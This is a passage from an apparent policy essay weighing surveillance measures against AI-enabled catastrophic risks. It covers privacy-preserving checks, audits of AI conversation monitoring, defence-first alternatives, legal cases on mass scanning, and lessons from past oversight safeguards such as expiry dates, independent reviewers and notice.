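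In 2020 Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues described one family of alternatives, which they called "structured transparency". It aims to let someone learn a particular fact and nothing else. For example, an airport sniffer dog can indicate that a suitcase contains explosives without anyone seeing the owner's clothes or letters.

Cryptography can do the same for records. Suppose a government wants to know whether any cloud customer is on its sanctions list, but the provider doesn't want to hand over its customers' names and the government doesn't want to reveal its list. They can use a method related to the one Diffie and Hellman published in 1976:

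1. The provider scrambles each customer's identity number with a secret key and sends the results to the government.
2. The government scrambles these again with its own secret key and returns them in the same order.
3. The government scrambles the numbers on its list with its key and sends them to the provider, which scrambles them again with its own.
4. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so a number that appears on both lists produces the same final result. The provider sees which customers match.

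In symbols, if x is the customer's number in a suitable mathematical form and a and b are the two keys, then (x^a)^b = (x^b)^a. The provider learns which customers match and can report them. The government learns how many customers the provider has, but not who the non-matching customers are.

A government could still add journalists' names to the list, and the provider would not notice until one of them matched, so an independent official would have to check the list beforehand. American law could also make such a system too easy to use. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court reasoned that a dog's sniff of luggage was not a search because it revealed only whether the bag contained illegal drugs. If courts treated a narrow digital check the same way, police might run it on everybody without a warrant. When the Court extended the rule to a traffic stop in 2005, Justice Souter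 dissented, arguing that dogs often make mistakes.

The method works for facts that someone can define in advance, such as whether a chip is in Malaysia or whether a training run exceeded 10^26 operations. A government therefore has little excuse for collecting location histories or a developer's training data to check such facts. But software cannot look up whether a user means to kill someone. A program that answers yes or no to that question is only a classifier, and it will produce false alarms.

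Audits are another way to limit how much is learned about individuals. An auditor examines how a company secures its models, tests them and handles warnings, as Illinois will require from 2028. Auditors could also read a small confidential sample of flagged and unflagged conversations to estimate how often a company's monitoring is wrong. Audits cannot replace monitoring, because they would not find a lone plotter, but they can show whether the monitoring should continue.

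### Whether better defences would do instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton, made the best-known case for relying on defences in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. They argue that a model often lacks the context needed to identify a harmful request. The same persuasive email, for example, could be used for marketing or fraud. They would therefore put most of the effort into defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters, web browsers and safer software. They also oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands, because such policies are hard to enforce and leave society depending on a few companies not to fail.

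Defences such as better ventilation and faster vaccines involve much less surveillance, and they work against attackers whom no monitoring would catch, such as a foreign agency or someone with a private copy of an open model. They would also help against natural epidemics. The British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October, with up to £300 million in public money and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

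Critics reply that the defences may come too late. Scientists had the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, but the first thoroughly tested vaccine reached the public eleven months later. Software can be fixed faster, but the fixes are slow to be installed. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts by exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that defenders in critical services need reliable tools before they can adopt AI, whereas attackers can use whatever works. AI's hacking ability is also improving faster than *AI as Normal Technology* suggests it would. In April 2026 a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time, and by December two models had completed AISI's much harder simulation.

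The reply is strongest for biological threats, where a single failure could kill millions before any defence was ready. It is weaker for most hacking, because victims can usually restore their systems. The *International AI Safety Report* says prevention should be expected to fail sometimes and treats resilience as one layer of defence among several. The main dispute is over how much monitoring is still necessary once less intrusive defences are in place.

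Many governments have not put less intrusive measures in place. Someone who wants to make a virus from a published sequence generally needs to buy synthetic DNA, and the companies that sell it can screen their customers and orders. This screening affects a small number of laboratories, at the point when someone tries to get the physical material. EconoTimes reports that Britain's screening guidance is still voluntary. A government that has not required DNA sellers to check their orders will have trouble showing that it needs to scan everyone's conversations for biological threats.

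Several other measures look broader than necessary, such as identity checks on people who rent the cheapest servers and a register of everyone who downloads an open model. The draft treaty's interviews and code inspections are harder to judge, because the treaty has no milder way to stop algorithms from improving. A narrower measure would fail if the fear of extinction behind the treaty is well founded, but the whole system is unnecessary if it isn't.

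### Small harms to many people

The last step weighs the gain against the harm to the people affected, and judges disagree about how to count harm that is tiny for each person but falls on millions. In 2020 England's Court of Appeal considered police cameras in Cardiff that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, who had walked past them, argued that the court should take account of everyone whose face the cameras had scanned. The judges refused, saying that the effect on him was negligible and that weighing the negligible effects on others was "not a question of simple multiplication".

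That reasoning would make it easy to justify scanning AI conversations. The court would focus on the 100,000 users the software flagged and give little weight to the 100 million it scanned but did not flag. Critics answer that such a system puts a whole population under surveillance, which is different from briefly looking at many individuals separately. British legislation partly reflects this view. Janjeva and colleagues point out that it has special rules for large personal datasets because most of the people in them are of no interest to the intelligence agencies.

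The critics have the better argument where people change their behaviour because they know the system exists. Little is lost if one person avoids an article about terrorism, but if a fifth of readers do, public debate suffers, including for people who never noticed the surveillance. A court that considers each person's case separately will miss that harm.

Bridges won on other grounds, because the court held that the rules gave the police too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. Small intrusions on many people may be tolerable, but only under rules that limit what officers can do.

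The intrusions are meant to prevent a catastrophe that would be enormous but whose likelihood is unknown. Suppose an engineered pandemic would kill ten million people. If scanning conversations reduced the annual chance of one by 1 in 100,000, it would save an average of 100 lives a year. If it reduced the chance by 1 in 10 million, it would save one. If each of the 100 million users would pay $5 a year not to be scanned, the privacy cost is $500 million a year. At $10 million a life, the benefit of scanning is twice that cost on the first estimate and a fiftieth of it on the second. No one has evidence to show which estimate is more accurate.

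People who worry about catastrophe say that uncertainty is a reason for caution, since a society can recover from an unnecessary surveillance programme but not from extinction. This is a fair point, and it would be reckless to wait for an attack to prove the threat. But the argument can justify almost any measure, because a large enough disaster outweighs any harm to civil liberties, even if the measure hardly reduces the risk. It also ignores the disasters that surveillance could cause. Bostrom himself lists help for despots among the objections to mass surveillance, and a lasting tyranny might be as hard to reverse as the harm the surveillance was meant to prevent.

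Supporters of a measure should have to show evidence that it lowers the risk, and the more intrusive the measure, the more evidence they should need. A check that reveals only whether a chip is in a given country needs little justification. Identity checks on customers who spend over $100 million need only slightly more. Scanning conversations for signs of mass-casualty weapons is probably justified if a trained person reviews each case before anyone contacts the police and the company publishes its results. Scanning the same conversations for every kind of crime would need evidence that no company has offered. Inspecting private computers for forbidden models would be far more intrusive and easy to evade, so it is hard to imagine enough evidence to justify it.

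### Which safeguards worked

Prior approval by a judge has a mixed record. It failed for the phone records because the secret court heard only from the government and approved a whole programme at a time. Judges did better with individuals. Anming Hu's trial judge acquitted him after looking closely at what NASA had been told, though by then he had lost his job and spent more than a year under indictment. Judges seem to help most when they review evidence about a named person before the harm is done. Such review would suit requests for a particular user's chats, but not the scanning itself, which has no named suspect.

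Expiry dates worked better than their reputation suggests because they forced a power's supporters to win a vote to keep it. Section 215 expired on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress passed a law that revived it but phased out the bulk collection of phone records. Congress then let the authority for the successor programme lapse in 2020. The patent secrecy law of 1951 had no expiry date, and officials were still issuing hundreds of new orders a year under it decades later. Section 702's authority expired in June 2026, but collection could continue for months under approvals already granted. An AI law should be drafted so that approvals expire along with the power.

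Independent reviewers produced the best evidence in the nine cases. The National Research Council's committee on cryptography and the oversight board on phone records both had access to secret material, and each asked what the measure it reviewed had achieved that a narrower one would not have. But neither could order a change, and the president was able to leave the board without a quorum by dismissing members. A review body for AI monitoring would need members who are hard to remove and a legal right to see false alarms as well as successes.

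Notice mattered more than any of these safeguards, since the others often began to work only after someone found out about the intrusion. The ACLU could not have sued over the phone records without the leaked order. The Israeli scientists could fight their secrecy order because they knew about it. Telling a suspect immediately can ruin an investigation, but notice can come later. Federal wiretap law generally requires officials to tell the people named in an order within 90 days after the wiretap ends, unless a judge agrees to a delay. No similar rule protects a bank customer named in a suspicious activity report or a ChatGPT user referred to the police and then cleared. A duty to tell such people afterwards would also give companies a reason to be careful about whom they report.

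The largest measured improvement followed a software change in mid-2021, when the FBI stopped including Section 702 data in its searches by default. Its searches of that data for information about Americans fell from about 2.9 million in 2021 to 119,383 in 2022, according to the US intelligence community's annual figures, although one large hacking investigation had inflated the 2021 total. The change cost little, but it came only after hundreds of thousands of improper searches. Designers of AI monitoring can make similar choices at the start, such as deleting unflagged conversations quickly and restricting flagged ones to staff who have a reason to read them. An agency can reverse such settings without telling anyone, so the law should require them and an outside inspector should check them.
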